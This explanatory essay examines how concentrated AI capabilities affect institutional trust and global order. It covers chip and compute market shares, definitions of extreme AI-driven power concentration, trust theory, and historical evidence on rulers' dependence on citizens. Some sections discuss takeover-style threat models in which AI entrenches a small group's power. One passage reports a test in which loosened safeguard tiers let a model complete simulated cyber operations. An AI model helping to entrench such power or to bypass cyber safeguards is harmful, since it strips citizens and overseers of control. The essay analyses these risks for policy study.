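# How the concentration or distribution of AI capabilities could affect trust in institutions and the global order

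## What do concentrated AI, institutional trust and global order mean?

Artificial intelligence (AI) is software that does work that otherwise takes human thought, such as writing computer programs, recognising faces or answering questions about the law. Control of the most advanced AI can matter even to people who never use it themselves. A bank can use AI to judge a person's loan application, and a tax office, an employer or an army can use it on the same person without asking. A supplier that can alter the system or switch it off then has some influence over decisions about people who may not know the supplier exists.

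AI capabilities are what AI systems can do for those who control or can use them. They are concentrated when a few actors control most of some layer of AI, and distributed when many independent actors hold or can use comparable capabilities. People who disagree about whether AI is concentrated often have different layers in mind.

### The layers of AI

The most physical layer of AI is chips, the specialised processors it runs on. Data centres house large numbers of chips, and their owners rent out compute, the hardware and processing time needed to train and run models. Developers use this compute to build models, and the most capable models at a given time are called frontier models. Access is a separate layer because a developer can keep a model in-house, sell its use on terms that may soon change, or publish its trained parameters. Publishing them makes it an open-weight model, which anyone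 with suitable hardware can run. The last layer is the income from all of this, which does not necessarily go to the people who use AI most.

*Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (Cen, Gailmard and colleagues, 2026) calls an organisation upstream of another when it provides inputs that the other needs for its AI work. The paper catalogues about 9,700 organisations, drawn from more than 13,000 public documents. The catalogue omits private deals and is densest around the 36 large model providers from which the search began. The industry has many participants, but their number doesn't show who depends on whom. For example, a start-up may sell a legal assistant that uses one company's model, in a second company's data centre, on a third company's chips. The start-up is formally independent, but any of the three could raise its costs or put it out of business.

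Economists call it foreclosure when a firm that controls a bottleneck denies an input to its rivals. Companies that work at several layers are the most tempted to do this, such as a cloud provider that also trains models and therefore supplies its own competitors. In the single-author working paper *Artificial Intelligence*, Akimitsu (2026) argues from this mechanism that a firm or state with sole control of an input controls whatever others make from it.

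AI can be highly concentrated at one layer and widely distributed at another, so whether it is becoming more democratic depends on whether one looks at use, ownership, compute or income. Suppose that a billion people use chatbots, but five firms own every model behind them. If those firms then publish their models' parameters, many others can own working copies that no firm can recall, but most of the new owners may still have to rent compute from the same three cloud companies. Income can also be concentrated when access is not. Stead and Hobbs, in *Defining Extreme AI-driven Power Concentration*, describe a developer that makes its systems available to almost everyone and still captures nearly all of the economic benefit.

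The stakes of concentrated AI depend on how much of the economy comes to rely on it. A general-purpose technology is one that most of the economy uses, that keeps improving, and that prompts further inventions. Electricity is the usual example. It lit houses and drove factory machines, and it made radio and the computer possible. Akimitsu treats AI as a technology of this kind. If that is right, control over an upstream layer of AI would affect hospitals, farms and courts, whereas control over the supply of razor blades affects only the market for razor blades.

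### Measuring concentration

The standard yardstick is the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, or HHI. According to ProMarket's *An Explainer on How Market Concentration Is Measured* (2024), Albert Hirschman and Orris Herfindahl arrived at it independently, Hirschman in 1945 while studying patterns of trade and Herfindahl in 1950 while studying the American steel industry. The calculation squares each firm's market share, in per cent, and adds up the squares:

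HHI = s₁² + s₂² + … + sₙ²

Four firms with shares of 40, 30, 20 and 10 per cent give an index of 1,600 + 900 + 400 + 100 = 3,000. Ten firms with 10 per cent each give 10 × 100 = 1,000, and a monopoly gives the maximum, 100² = 10,000. Squaring the shares gives large firms extra weight, so the leader in the four-firm market has 40 per cent of sales but contributes more than half of the index.

Dividing 10,000 by the index gives the number of equal firms that would produce the same score. The four-firm market is as concentrated as one with 3.3 equal firms. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's page *Herfindahl-Hirschman Index*, American competition authorities generally regard a market between 1,000 and 1,800 as moderately concentrated and one above 1,800 as highly concentrated. They also look at how much a merger would raise the index. If the two smallest firms in the example merged,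 the shares would be 40, 30 and 30, and the index would rise from 3,000 to 3,400. In a highly concentrated market, the authorities presume that a merger will probably increase market power if it raises the index by more than 100 points.

The index depends on what is counted. Akimitsu used usage shares from OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to many different models, and got an index of 1,149 for frontier models in July 2026. *Tiered Super-Moore's Law* (2026) used other market shares and got 2,086 for the first quarter of the same year. The official threshold for a highly concentrated market lies between the two figures. *Tiered Super-Moore's Law* calls its own result "moderately concentrated", which fits the threshold of 2,500 that the authorities used from 2010 but not the present one. Grouping matters even more than the data source. Akimitsu got an index of around 500 when grouping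 frontier models by developer, and above 5,000 when grouping them by the developer's country. A competition lawyer looking at developers and a foreign minister looking at countries could therefore correctly reach opposite conclusions about the same models.

A second weakness is that the formula treats every firm as separate. Cen and colleagues recorded investments, partnerships and ownership stakes because these links create dependence that a list of market shares does not show. Two model developers that depend on the same cloud company for money and compute count as two competitors in the index, even though a single decision by that company could affect both.

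A high score can also overstate a firm's power. As Akimitsu concedes, a large share gives a firm little power over prices where newcomers can enter easily or where the buyer is powerful. Access to supply may also matter more than price. Gallium, a metal used in chips, makes up a negligible part of a finished chip's cost, so even a steep price rise barely changes what the chip costs, but a complete cut-off could stop production.

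For relations between countries, the most serious omission in an index of market shares is probably that it cannot show when a small lead would decide a conflict. Suppose two rival states have 52 and 48 per cent of the world's AI compute. The index is 5,008, only eight points higher than for an even split, and no competition authority would notice the difference. But if the state with 52 per cent is first, by a few months, to build a system that can blind the other's air defences, that small lead could settle a war. Whether so narrow a lead could have that effect is a matter of forecast, since nobody has observed such a case.

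### From market share to power

The index does not measure power. The sociologist Max Weber defined power as the probability that one actor in a social relationship can carry out his own will "despite resistance". Stead and Hobbs adapt this definition, describing power as an actor's ability to secure the outcomes it favours, even when others resist. A company can have a large market share because everyone likes its product, but it has power in Weber's sense only to the extent that it would still get its way if customers, employees or a parliament objected.

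Stead and Hobbs define an extreme form of AI-driven power concentration by three components, all of which must be present.

The first is acquisition, in which AI enables one actor or a small group to gain a great deal of economic, political, military or epistemic power (control over what people know and believe). The actor may have better models than anyone else. This lead could develop gradually, or suddenly through an intelligence explosion, a hypothesised period in which AI systems improve AI systems very rapidly. Someone could also gain a lead instantly by hacking the systems or taking them by force. Other routes are controlling hardware and combining ordinary AI with an older advantage, as when a government with a large security apparatus adds AI to it.

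The next condition is disempowerment of the majority. The actor must use its power against others, not just hold it, so that most people lose political influence, economic standing, physical security or the means of informed debate.

The last part of the definition is entrenchment, which means that the new arrangement reinforces itself until nobody can meaningfully contest or reverse it. Rulers have always needed the cooperation of generals, officials and workers, who might refuse, and Stead and Hobbs worry that loyal AI systems could remove that need. They also consider entrenchment through a capability lead that helps its holder extend it, and through societies' dependence on a system to which they no longer have an alternative.

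A firm with nine-tenths of a market may meet the definition's first condition, but it does not meet the third if a court could still break it up. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) similarly excludes handing decisions over to AI from what it calls permanent human disempowerment, as long as people keep effective decision rights, options for replacing the system, and institutions that can revise the arrangement.

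Other researchers use a much wider category. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey of 272 experts, describes AI-driven concentration of power and resources within certain groups, leading to unequal benefits and growing inequality. According to one comment in the survey, centralisation is already happening, since ten companies, most of them now AI companies, account for so much of the S&P 500, an index of large American firms. This is decent evidence that stock-market value is concentrated, but not that a majority has lost the power to resist, let alone permanently. Researchers can already measure what the wide definition covers, while the narrow one describes a scenario. Much of the disagreement over whether AI power concentration is "real" comes from switching between the two definitions.

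### Trust, trustworthiness and legitimacy

Institutional trust is people's expectation that a government, court, company or other body will act competently and fairly. *Drivers of trust over time* (2026), from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), defines trust as the belief that another person or an institution will behave as well as one expects. The OECD, whose members are mostly rich democracies, runs a large survey that asks people how much they trust their national government on a scale from 0 to 10. It counts answers of 6 or more as high or moderately high trust, and the average share of such answers was 40 per cent in 2025. The survey also asks about what the OECD calls drivers of trust. Two of these, reliability and responsiveness to people's needs, concern competence. The others, integrity, openness and fairness, concern values.

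For the political theorist Russell Hardin, trust requires more than a favourable expectation. In a passage from his *Trust and Trustworthiness* (2002) that InterPARES Trust reproduces, he describes trust as "encapsulated interest", meaning that I trust you because I think you value our continuing relationship and so have your own reason to take my interests into account. *Finding Trust in Government* reports that he held that most citizens of large modern societies cannot trust their government at all, because they lack the knowledge that this kind of trust requires. On that view, the OECD's question measures something real, perhaps confidence, but wrongly calls it trust.

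Farrell's *Trust, Distrust, and Power* cites Lawrence Becker's argument that calculating trust of the kind Hardin describes is ultimately indistinguishable from knowledge and power. If I can punish you for cheating me, I may expect you to behave well without trusting you at all. Farrell thinks Becker oversimplifies, but the worry is fair when one side is far stronger than the other.

The OECD's broader notion of trust is more practical for everyday use, but Hardin's account includes something that surveys can miss. A government that needs its citizens' taxes, labour and military service has a reason to maintain its relationship with them. Stead and Hobbs list the automation of work, armies and law enforcement among the ways power could become entrenched. Such automation would weaken the government's reason to maintain the relationship and, on Hardin's account, the citizens' grounds for trust,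 even if they still told pollsters that they trusted the government. This is an inference from two theories, and no one has tested it.

An institution is trustworthy if it deserves trust, whether or not people trust it. In her talk *What would it really take to 'rebuild trust'?*, the philosopher Onora O'Neill rejects the common aim of raising trust in general. She gives the example of people who trusted the fraudster Bernard Madoff with their savings and would have been better off trusting him less. "More trust is not an intelligent aim in this life," she says, arguing that people should instead aim to trust only the trustworthy.

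Distrust of government also has a respectable history. According to the summary of Hardin's book *Trust* on Wiley-VCH's website, it appears in the work of David Hume and James Madison, and Madison helped design a constitution that lets the branches of government block one another. The OECD wants governments to earn more trust, but even it considers it healthy for trust in democracies to rise and fall, because these changes give institutions a reason to improve.

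AI could widen the gap between trust and trustworthiness in either direction. A government with very persuasive AI systems might raise its trust score without changing its conduct, which would be a bad outcome despite the higher score. A scrupulous court might lose public confidence it deserves because forged recordings of its judges circulate online. Trust figures alone therefore cannot show whether a change in the control of AI has been good for institutions.

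Legitimacy is an institution's accepted right to make binding decisions. People can accept that right without trusting the institution. A voter whose party lost may distrust the new government but still pay its taxes because it won the election. Trust without legitimacy is just as common, and more relevant to AI companies. Someone may rely on a company's model for medical advice every day and still deny that the company has the right to decide what a whole country may ask about medicine. If a few developers come to make such decisions in practice, through the rules they build into their models, competence alone will not give them the right to do so.

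### Global order

Global order is the distribution of power among states, together with the rules and organisations through which they deal with each other. States draw power from their armies and economies, and the rules and organisations include trade agreements, arms treaties and the United Nations. Rules such as treaties can outlast the balance of power that produced them, and states then argue about whether the rules still bind them.

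In 1945, as Akimitsu recounts, Hirschman argued that a large state can steer trade towards smaller partners and later exploit the dependence this creates. Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman extended the idea to global networks in 2019. They argued that a state with jurisdiction over a network's central points can shut adversaries out and gather information from whatever flows through. AI has several such points, from chip factories to the data centres where other countries' ministries may run their models. A government that rents its AI from abroad can use it only while a foreign company, and the state that licenses that company, are willing to keep supplying it.

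## How concentrated are AI capabilities now?

The physical layers of AI are highly concentrated. One company designs most AI chips, another manufactures most of the advanced ones, and five own most of the compute. Finished models spread more easily, especially when developers publish the parameters. Stead and Hobbs write that Nvidia accounted for 83 per cent of AI chip sales by value in the first quarter of 2026, that the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC makes around 90 per cent of the most advanced chips, and that Amazon, Microsoft and Google together account for over two-thirds of AI compute. The general picture is right, but the last two figures were probably originally measurements of something else.

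### Chip sales and manufacture

Nvidia designs chips and pays other companies to make them. It reported data-centre revenue of $107.6 billion for the quarter that ended on 25 October 2026, 110 per cent more than a year earlier. Calculating its market share would also require other companies' sales. Stead and Hobbs do not explain how the 83 per cent figure was calculated.

A company's share of AI chips can differ a lot depending on whether it is measured in money or computing power. *AI Chip Sales*, a database from the research organisation Epoch AI, values Nvidia's chips at the price customers pay. It values the chips Google designs, called TPUs, at what Google pays its suppliers, because Google was their only direct customer until 2026. Nvidia keeps about three-quarters of its revenue after production costs, and this margin raises its share by value. Epoch measures computing power in H100-equivalents,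 the number of Nvidia H100 chips that would match it on paper. Google's TPUs made up almost 4 million of the roughly 20 million H100-equivalents sold worldwide by the end of 2025. All other chips made up slightly more than 80 per cent of the total, but that includes chips from Amazon, AMD and China's Huawei, so Nvidia's own share was below 80 per cent.

Nvidia's customers have become more varied. According to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion*, the largest data-centre companies spent $60.1 billion with Nvidia in the October quarter, up 71 per cent in a year. Smaller AI clouds, industry and other businesses spent $47.5 billion, up 195 per cent. The largest companies' share of these purchases fell from about 69 to 56 per cent over the year, although it rose slightly in the latest quarter. Control of computing power may have spread less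 than these sales suggest. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* notes that Microsoft rents some compute from smaller clouds and then rents it out to its own customers.

Chip designers such as Nvidia hire foundries to manufacture their chips. TSMC took a record 72.5 per cent of the foundry market in the second quarter of 2026, according to estimates by the research firm TrendForce reported in Focus Taiwan's *TSMC's market share hits record 72.5% in Q2* (2026). *陸三大晶圓代工廠第2季合計市占率8.5% 低於去年水準*, from the Taiwanese news site 聯合新聞網, puts TSMC's share a year earlier at 70.2 per cent. It gives Samsung, the runner-up, only 5.9 per cent. The three leading Chinese foundries together had 8.5 per cent, down from about 9.7 per cent in 2022, despite heavy investment in factories for older kinds of chip. The five largest shares alone produce a Herfindahl-Hirschman index of about 5,350, roughly three times the American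 threshold for a highly concentrated market.

TrendForce counts all foundry work, including chips for televisions and laptops, while the 90 per cent figure covers only advanced chips. *How Taiwan came to dominate the global chip industry* (Klingler-Vidra, 2026) also puts TSMC's share at more than 90 per cent. A likely source is a Boston Consulting Group estimate, reproduced by Statista, that Taiwan makes 92 per cent of logic chips with components smaller than 10 nanometres. Logic chips do the computing, while memory chips store data. The estimate is for Taiwan as a whole, not for TSMC.

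The Semiconductor Industry Association, an American trade body, put Taiwan's share of such production much lower, at 69 per cent in 2022, with South Korea making the other 31 per cent, Tom's Hardware reports. If that estimate is more accurate, losing Taiwan's factories would still be a disaster for chip buyers, but they would have a substantial second source. TSMC's accounts can't be used to determine which estimate is right, because they cover its own sales and not its competitors' production. Processes labelled 7 nanometres or finer brought in 79 per cent of TSMC's revenue from wafers, the discs on which it makes chips, in the third quarter of 2026, according to Market Business News' *TSMC forecasts another sales jump after profit rises 68.7%*.

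### Who owns the compute

Google, Microsoft, Amazon, Meta and Oracle own over 70 per cent of the world's AI compute, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026). Google alone owns about a quarter. Epoch AI estimates that the five companies' combined share rose from 63 per cent in the first quarter of 2024 to 71 per cent at the end of 2025.

Stead and Hobbs attribute a similar share to only three companies, which is too high by Epoch's numbers. Meta owned about 2.3 million H100-equivalents, more than a tenth of the total. That leaves about 60 per cent for Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Oracle together, and less for the first three alone. Stead and Hobbs may have combined two other claims. Epoch AI wrote in one post that five companies control about two-thirds of compute. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, attributes two-thirds of the cloud computing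 market to Amazon, Microsoft and Google's parent company, but that market includes ordinary storage and business software as well as AI.

The imbalance is even greater by country. Epoch estimates that Chinese companies owned just over 5 per cent of AI compute at the end of 2025, less than any one of the largest American owners, and that their share had fallen. The estimate leaves out smuggled chips and the compute that Chinese companies rent abroad. Epoch cites research by Grunewald and Fist suggesting that smugglers shipped over 100,000 Nvidia chips to China in 2024, but it doubts that smuggling supplies the millions needed to close much of the gap.

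Spending follows a similar pattern. The market research firm IDC (2026) estimated that the United States accounted for 75.7 per cent of AI infrastructure spending in the first quarter of 2026 and China for 8.7 per cent. Spending in the Middle East and Africa grew fastest, by 233 per cent in a year, but reached only $1.1 billion, or about 1 per cent of the world total.

Epoch assigns chips to companies and does not track which country the chips are in. Chips in an American company's data centre in the Gulf therefore count towards the American total, although the local government could send police into the building. In a dispute between states, the chips' location may matter as much as their owner's nationality.

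### Developers and users

OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all the chips they use, and Google DeepMind has to share Google's with other parts of the company. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) therefore estimates how much compute each leading developer used in December 2025 for research, training and running its models, rather than how many chips it owned.

| Developer | Median estimate (H100-equivalents) | 90 per cent interval |
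|---|---:|---:|
| OpenAI | 1,743,000 | 1,251,000–2,185,000 |
| Google DeepMind | 1,583,000 | 1,008,000–2,549,000 |
| Anthropic | 1,190,000 | 842,000–1,717,000 |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 996,000 | 606,000–1,638,000 |
| SpaceXAI | 615,000 | 551,000–700,000 |

The intervals for OpenAI and Google DeepMind are so wide that either may have been ahead. The five together probably used less than half of the AI compute then in operation, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). The other users probably include smaller developers, people running open-weight models, and the systems that choose advertisements and posts for social media. Compute use is therefore less concentrated than compute ownership. There is much less variety by country. Poleg's *Where frontier AI compute is concentrated* reports that the United States and China account for nearly all the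 estimated compute used to train the frontier models in an Epoch database.

Use by ordinary people is far more widespread. OpenAI alone serves around a billion users, according to Epoch. But a worldwide total doesn't show whether use differs between rich and poor countries, and spending on data centres is a poor guide to where users are, since a school in Nairobi can use a model that runs in Virginia. Even a count of users in each country would give the same weight to someone who asks a free chatbot for a recipe and to a bank that runs its fraud checks on a frontier model. Compute data is least helpful for working out how the benefits of use are divided by country or income.

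### What concentrates AI

Training a frontier model costs about the same whether ten people use it or a billion do. If F is the cost of research and training, n the number of users and c the cost of serving one more user, then

average cost per user = F/n + c

The fixed cost per user falls as a developer gains users. OpenAI spent $16 billion on cloud compute in 2025, according to media reports that Epoch cites, and roughly half of its compute went to research and training. As a rough illustration, that makes the fixed cost F about $8 billion, or $8 per user with a billion users. A rival with the same fixed cost but only 10 million users would need $800 from each to cover it.

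F is also rising. OpenAI's president testified that the company would spend $50 billion on compute in 2026. Chip manufacturing has the same economics. TSMC's capital expenditure in the first nine months of 2026 was $40.6 billion, according to Market Business News, and a newcomer would have to invest on a comparable scale before selling its first advanced chip.

When chips are scarce, companies that can pay early have an advantage. Epoch reported in May 2026 that the hourly price of renting AI chips had risen by about 30 per cent that year, and thought OpenAI and Anthropic were the most likely cause. Tom's Hardware reports that Nvidia's commitments to buy supplies and manufacturing capacity rose from $279 billion to $390 billion in the three months to October. Most of the increase came from multi-year contracts for memory chips, which leave fewer of them for smaller chip designers.

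Even a large developer may have to rent data centres from a competitor. Anthropic has agreed to rent all of Colossus 1, a data centre belonging to xAI (now SpaceXAI), and part of a second one, for up to $15 billion a year. Electricity is another constraint. OpenAI's data centres had a capacity of 1.9 gigawatts at the end of 2025, enough for about 1.5 million American homes, and OpenAI forecasts more than 10 gigawatts in 2027, an amount few companies can obtain.

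Epoch uses a simple calculation to show how quickly the use of compute could concentrate. Suppose that OpenAI and Anthropic together use 20 per cent of the world's AI compute, that their compute quadruples every year, and that the world's triples. After t years their share is

20 per cent × (4/3)ᵗ

This comes to 41 per cent after two and a half years and 84 per cent after five. Epoch offers this as an illustration, and the growth could well stop earlier. Once the two companies used most of the world's compute, their compute could grow no faster than total production. For it to keep quadrupling, the industry would have to more than double its investment every year, starting from perhaps $1 trillion in 2027. Epoch thinks this is feasible only if AI dramatically speeds up economic growth.

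AI that speeds up AI research could make a lead grow by itself. A developer with a better model can use it to write code and plan experiments, and so finish its next model sooner. A six-month lead would stay the same if every developer moved at the same speed, but it would grow if each developer's speed depended on the quality of its own model. Rivals could limit this by buying access to the leader's model for their own research, unless the leader keeps it in-house.

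Chips may be another limit, since experiments need compute and planning them faster may only leave more of them waiting for it. Epoch has estimated that most of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024 went to experiments and other research rather than final training runs. If so, automated research would favour whoever has the most chips rather than spread capabilities more widely.

### What spreads AI

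The cost of reproducing an existing AI capability falls quickly. Epoch estimates that AI chips become about 30 per cent more cost-effective each year. At that rate, a training run that costs $100 million today would cost about $46 million in three years, even with no improvement in the training method. Universities and medium-sized countries can eventually afford what only frontier developers could afford before. This does not mean they can catch up, because OpenAI's compute quadrupled in both 2024 and 2025. Cheaper technology also does not guarantee cheaper access if demand grows faster, as the rise in rental prices in 2026 shows.

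Published methods help followers even more. Google researchers published the transformer, the design behind today's chatbots, in 2017, and other developers now use it in models for biology, robotics and social media feeds. Followers who know which experiments worked do not have to pay for those that failed. If experiments take more compute than final training runs, as Epoch's estimate for OpenAI suggests, this saves followers most of the spending on compute. These savings also give leading developers a reason to publish less.

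Users of an open-weight model pay to run it but not to train it. Epoch describes open-weight models, such as those of the Chinese developer DeepSeek, as not too far behind the leaders in quality, and thinks demand for them may be surging. The large cloud companies host open-weight models alongside those of OpenAI and Anthropic.

Researchers usually measure how far open-weight models lag by the number of months since the best closed models first performed as well as the best open-weight models do now. Epoch put the lag at four months in May 2026. In July, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, put it at four to seven months, but only for cyber tasks. The two estimates are compatible because an open-weight model can lag further in one skill than it does overall.

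A lag in months is a poor measure of the gap in ability, which depends on how much the leaders improved in that time. A lag also matters more for some uses than others. A school that wants a mathematics tutor loses almost nothing by waiting four months for a newer model, but a bank may lose a great deal if its attackers get that model before it does.

### What developers hold back

AI developers have some capabilities that the public cannot use. In April 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model unusually good at finding and exploiting weaknesses in software, and gave selected organisations access through Project Glasswing. By June, a few Indian organisations also had access, according to Free Press Journal's *Few Indian Entities Get Access To Anthropic's Mythos AI Model*. Their names are not public, so it is unclear whether the Indian government was among them.

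The American government then took control of who could use the next version, Mythos 5. On 12 June it ordered Anthropic to withdraw public access because of risks to national security. Two weeks later the Commerce Department allowed Anthropic to release the model to some "trusted partners", according to a letter seen by Reuters and described in CNA's *US allows Anthropic to release Mythos to 'trusted partners'* (2026). The News International's *US approves Anthropic's Mythos AI for over 100 organizations* (2026) reports that over 100 organisations were approved, all of them American.

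Access has since widened, but not to the public. CNA's *Anthropic opens its most powerful AI models to more security teams* reports that Anthropic set up three tiers of access for vetted security teams in October. According to Help Net Security's *Anthropic loosens Claude’s cyber restrictions for verified defenders* (2026), government organisations can apply to the lowest tier to protect their own systems, and government teams that simulate attacks can apply to the middle one. The highest tier is for testing systems such as power grids and interbank payments, and Anthropic and the American government jointly review each applicant.

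By 1 December, vetted security teams in the American public sector could use Mythos 5.2 on a part of Amazon's cloud reserved for government work, according to unwire.hk's *Anthropic Claude 進駐美國政府雲端 即刻查出 12.9 萬漏洞* (2026). Approved customers there can also use it for work covered by American arms-export rules. The United States thus receives the model and helps decide who else may have its least restricted form. Foreign governments may be able to apply for the lower tiers, but this coverage doesn't name any that have received access.

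OpenAI restricted GPT-6 Astra differently in September 2026. It gave paying customers a version that refuses advanced cyber requests, and gave only a small group of testers access to its full cyber capabilities.

One of Anthropic's own tests shows how much such restrictions can matter. The company had another model, Claude Opus 5.5, attempt ten simulated cyber operations five times each. The ordinary public safeguards blocked all 50 attempts at the first prompt. With the lowest tier's safeguards, 4 attempts succeeded, and with the middle tier's, 34 did. Ten operations are a small sample, but the model was the same throughout, so the difference came only from the safeguards.

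The benefits to approved users also appear large. Some Glasswing partners reported at least 129,000 verified software vulnerabilities between April and July. The consultancy Booz Allen said one analyst using Mythos Preview reviewed eight working systems in 12 days, a job that previously took a larger team several months. These claims come from the developer and its partners, who have an interest in good results.

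If the lag of four to seven months that the UK institute found also held for Mythos Preview, open-weight models would have matched its cyber abilities between August and November 2026. That is an extrapolation, and an exceptional model could take longer to match. Such restrictions may therefore give approved users a head start of months rather than a permanent advantage, unless the leaders begin to widen their lead.

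Chip manufacturing and compute ownership are becoming more concentrated, and the leading developers' use of compute probably is too. But chip buyers have become more varied over the past year, and open-weight models are spreading capabilities that were once at the frontier. A single estimate of Nvidia's market share cannot show a trend, and worldwide user totals cannot show whether poorer countries are catching up. The gap between private and public capabilities is the hardest to measure because outsiders usually learn of a model only when its developer announces it.

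## How could control of advanced AI weaken citizens against governments and companies?

The companies and governments that control the most capable AI could use it for work that now requires people. Citizens might then lose bargaining power even if they kept all their current legal rights, because a strike or a refusal to serve in the military puts pressure on an employer or government only if it needs those workers or soldiers.

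*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that governments look after their citizens because voters can remove them and because they cannot function without their citizens. The paper suggests that the second reason may matter more, although it attracts less attention. It cites the historical sociologist Charles Tilly, who argued in 1990 that states became more responsive because they relied on their people for labour, taxes and military service, and the political scientist Margaret Levi, who argued in 1988 that even collecting taxes depends on most people complying without constant force.

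### The dependence argument

The argument has four steps:

1. Rulers need people to work, pay taxes, fight and carry out orders.
2. People can refuse to do these things, or threaten to, so rulers make concessions to them.
3. Advanced AI could do much of this work instead.
4. Rulers would then have less reason to make new concessions or to honour old ones.

The people in the first step include the state's own staff. A tax inspector can overlook a small debt, a judge can read a harsh law narrowly, and a soldier can refuse to fire on a crowd. Autocrats need such people too. Kulveit and colleagues add that even autocrats who only wanted a more productive economy had to educate their subjects, and think this education helped South Korea and Taiwan become democracies two generations later.

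The third step can happen without a plot against the public. A government may automate its army because a rival has done so, or its tax office because software is cheaper than clerks. It may also prefer software because, if it stays under control, it won't take bribes or build a power base. Each of these decisions could be reasonable, and voters might support all of them.

The second step is the weakest, because being needed gives people leverage only if they can withhold their work together and survive the consequences. Through most of recorded history, rulers depended on peasants for food, taxes and soldiers, yet hardly any peasants could vote. Early factories also needed huge numbers of workers, but *The Varying Fortunes of Democratic Capitalism* (Boix, 2023) describes how wages in industrial Britain stagnated, labour's share of national income fell from around 60 per cent in 1800 to 45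 per cent by 1845, and full democracy remained out of the question.

The dependence argument therefore makes most sense as the claim that ordinary people may be unable to keep much power if governments and companies stop depending on them, even though that dependence did not guarantee them any power.

### A worked example

Suppose that an invented country produces 100 units of output a year and labour supplies 70 per cent of it. The citizens demand a reform, such as the vote, and threaten a general strike if they don't get it. The reform would cost the ruler 10 units. A strike has a 30 per cent chance of succeeding, and a successful strike would cost the ruler everything that labour supplies. The expected cost of refusing is

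0.30 × 70 = 21

This is more than 10, so the ruler grants the reform. Now suppose that AI takes over most of the work and labour supplies only 20 per cent of output. The expected cost of refusing falls to

0.30 × 20 = 6

and the ruler refuses. The strikers are as united and as angry as before, but they have less to withhold. The ruler's decision changes when labour's contribution falls below 10 ÷ 0.30, or about 33 units.

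Surveillance could have the same effect even if no work were automated. If it helped the police find the organisers early, and so cut the chance of a successful strike to 10 per cent, the expected loss from refusing would be 0.10 × 70 = 7.

The model assumes that a strike does damage in proportion to labour's share of output, but the remaining workers might include the technicians who keep the power stations running. If their strike could stop all production, the expected cost of refusing the reform would be 0.30 × 100 = 30 units, and the ruler would give in. The model also holds output constant. If AI raised output to 400 units, labour's 20 per cent would be 80 units and the expected cost of refusing would be 0.30 × 80 = 24 units, although the reform would probably also cost the ruler more because there would be more wealth to redistribute.

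The model also has a single ruler who has no conscience and faces no courts, rival parties or disloyal generals. It concerns people who do not yet have the vote. Taking the vote away is usually harder than refusing to grant it, because parties, judges and officials owe their positions to the existing system.

The speed of the decline also matters. If labour's share fell by one percentage point a year, it would take about 37 years to fall from 70 per cent to 33, giving voters around nine four-year terms to respond. At three points a year, they would have three terms. People who expect businesses and governments to adopt AI slowly therefore have a serious reply to the dependence argument.

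It is unclear from forecasts how fast the change would be. *Extreme power concentration*, an article by the career advice organisation 80,000 Hours, cites a survey in which leading AI researchers gave a 50 per cent chance that AI could do all human tasks by 2047. The survey's 50 per cent date for automating all occupations was 2116. The gap may partly reflect the time it takes to put a capability to use and partly how the questions were worded. The survey also predates the models of 2026.

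Slow adoption would give citizens time to respond, but they would have to notice the problem and act. Kulveit and colleagues think prosperity could hide citizens' loss of influence. People might have more money, safer streets and better public services while their say in government shrank, and they would have no obvious reason to object in any single year.

### Evidence from the history of the vote

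If rulers share power with people they fear, we would expect the right to vote to spread after events that frighten them. In March 1848, revolution was spreading across central Europe, and the king of Denmark could follow the news. On 18 March, with a crowd outside his palace, he hurriedly made concessions, including extending the right to vote to more people.

Aidt and Jensen (2014), in *Workers of the World, Unite!*, tested whether this was part of a pattern. They studied Europe from 1820 to 1938 and used revolutions in other countries to measure how threatened each country's rulers felt. They excluded a country's own revolutions because its own politics could have caused them. In their main analysis, which used 16 major revolutionary events, they compared the share of men who could vote in 12 western European countries and the timing of voting reforms in a wider group of 21, allowing for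 differences in income, education, urbanisation and war.

Each additional revolutionary event elsewhere in Europe was associated with an increase of about two percentage points in the share of men who could vote, with an estimated long-run effect of around 30 points. The odds of a reform rose by 75 per cent, which would raise a 10 per cent chance of reform in a given year to about 16 per cent.

Countries that were about to reform anyway might have been more exposed to revolutions abroad for some reason Aidt and Jensen could not measure. They calculated that such hidden factors would have to be 2.5 to 5.9 times as important as the measured ones to explain the whole result. This makes a coincidence fairly unlikely, though still possible.

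This is good evidence that fear of revolt spread the vote, but weaker evidence that dependence on labour did, since people can overthrow a ruler who does not need their work. Using AI to automate factories and offices would not by itself make a revolt less frightening, but using it to automate the police and the army might.

Aidt and Jensen's theoretical model, adapted from one by the economists Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson, shows how. A threatened elite can extend the vote or repress the opposition. It prefers to extend the vote if

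cost of repression > loss per year under democracy ÷ (1 − β)

where β, a number between 0 and 1, is the weight the elite gives to next year compared with this year. If democracy would cost the elite 1 unit a year and β is 0.95, the right-hand side is 1 ÷ 0.05 = 20. An elite that can repress the opposition for 15 units does so, and one that would have to spend 25 extends the vote. AI could make repression more attractive by making it cheaper. It could also increase what the elite stands to lose under democracy, if automation made the rich much richer and everyone else keener to tax them.

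In *Tearing at the Seams?*, von Knebel (2026) reviews the research on why democracies emerge and doubts that fear of revolt was the main cause, partly because countries with heavily armed populations are not noticeably more democratic. Libyans owned 15.5 guns per 100 people in 2007, but still needed NATO's air power to overthrow Muammar Gaddafi. However, gun ownership is a poor measure of the threat that rulers faced in 1848, and a revolt can be ruinous even for a ruler who defeats it, so Aidt and Jensen's comparison is the better test.

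Mass armies fit the dependence argument more directly. Governments that wanted millions of men to risk their lives, and everyone else to pay for the war, had a reason to offer political rights in return. Von Knebel notes that most of Europe's universal suffrage laws date from around major wars. By Boix's count, about a fifth of independent states had competitive elections and votes for all men in 1914, and 42 per cent did after the First World War. Aidt and Jensen also found some evidence that war led to reform. But the Russian Revolution frightened governments during the same war, so the effects of war and fear of revolution are hard to separate. Mass armies also didn't always bring political rights, since the Soviet Union later raised one of the largest armies in history without holding free elections.

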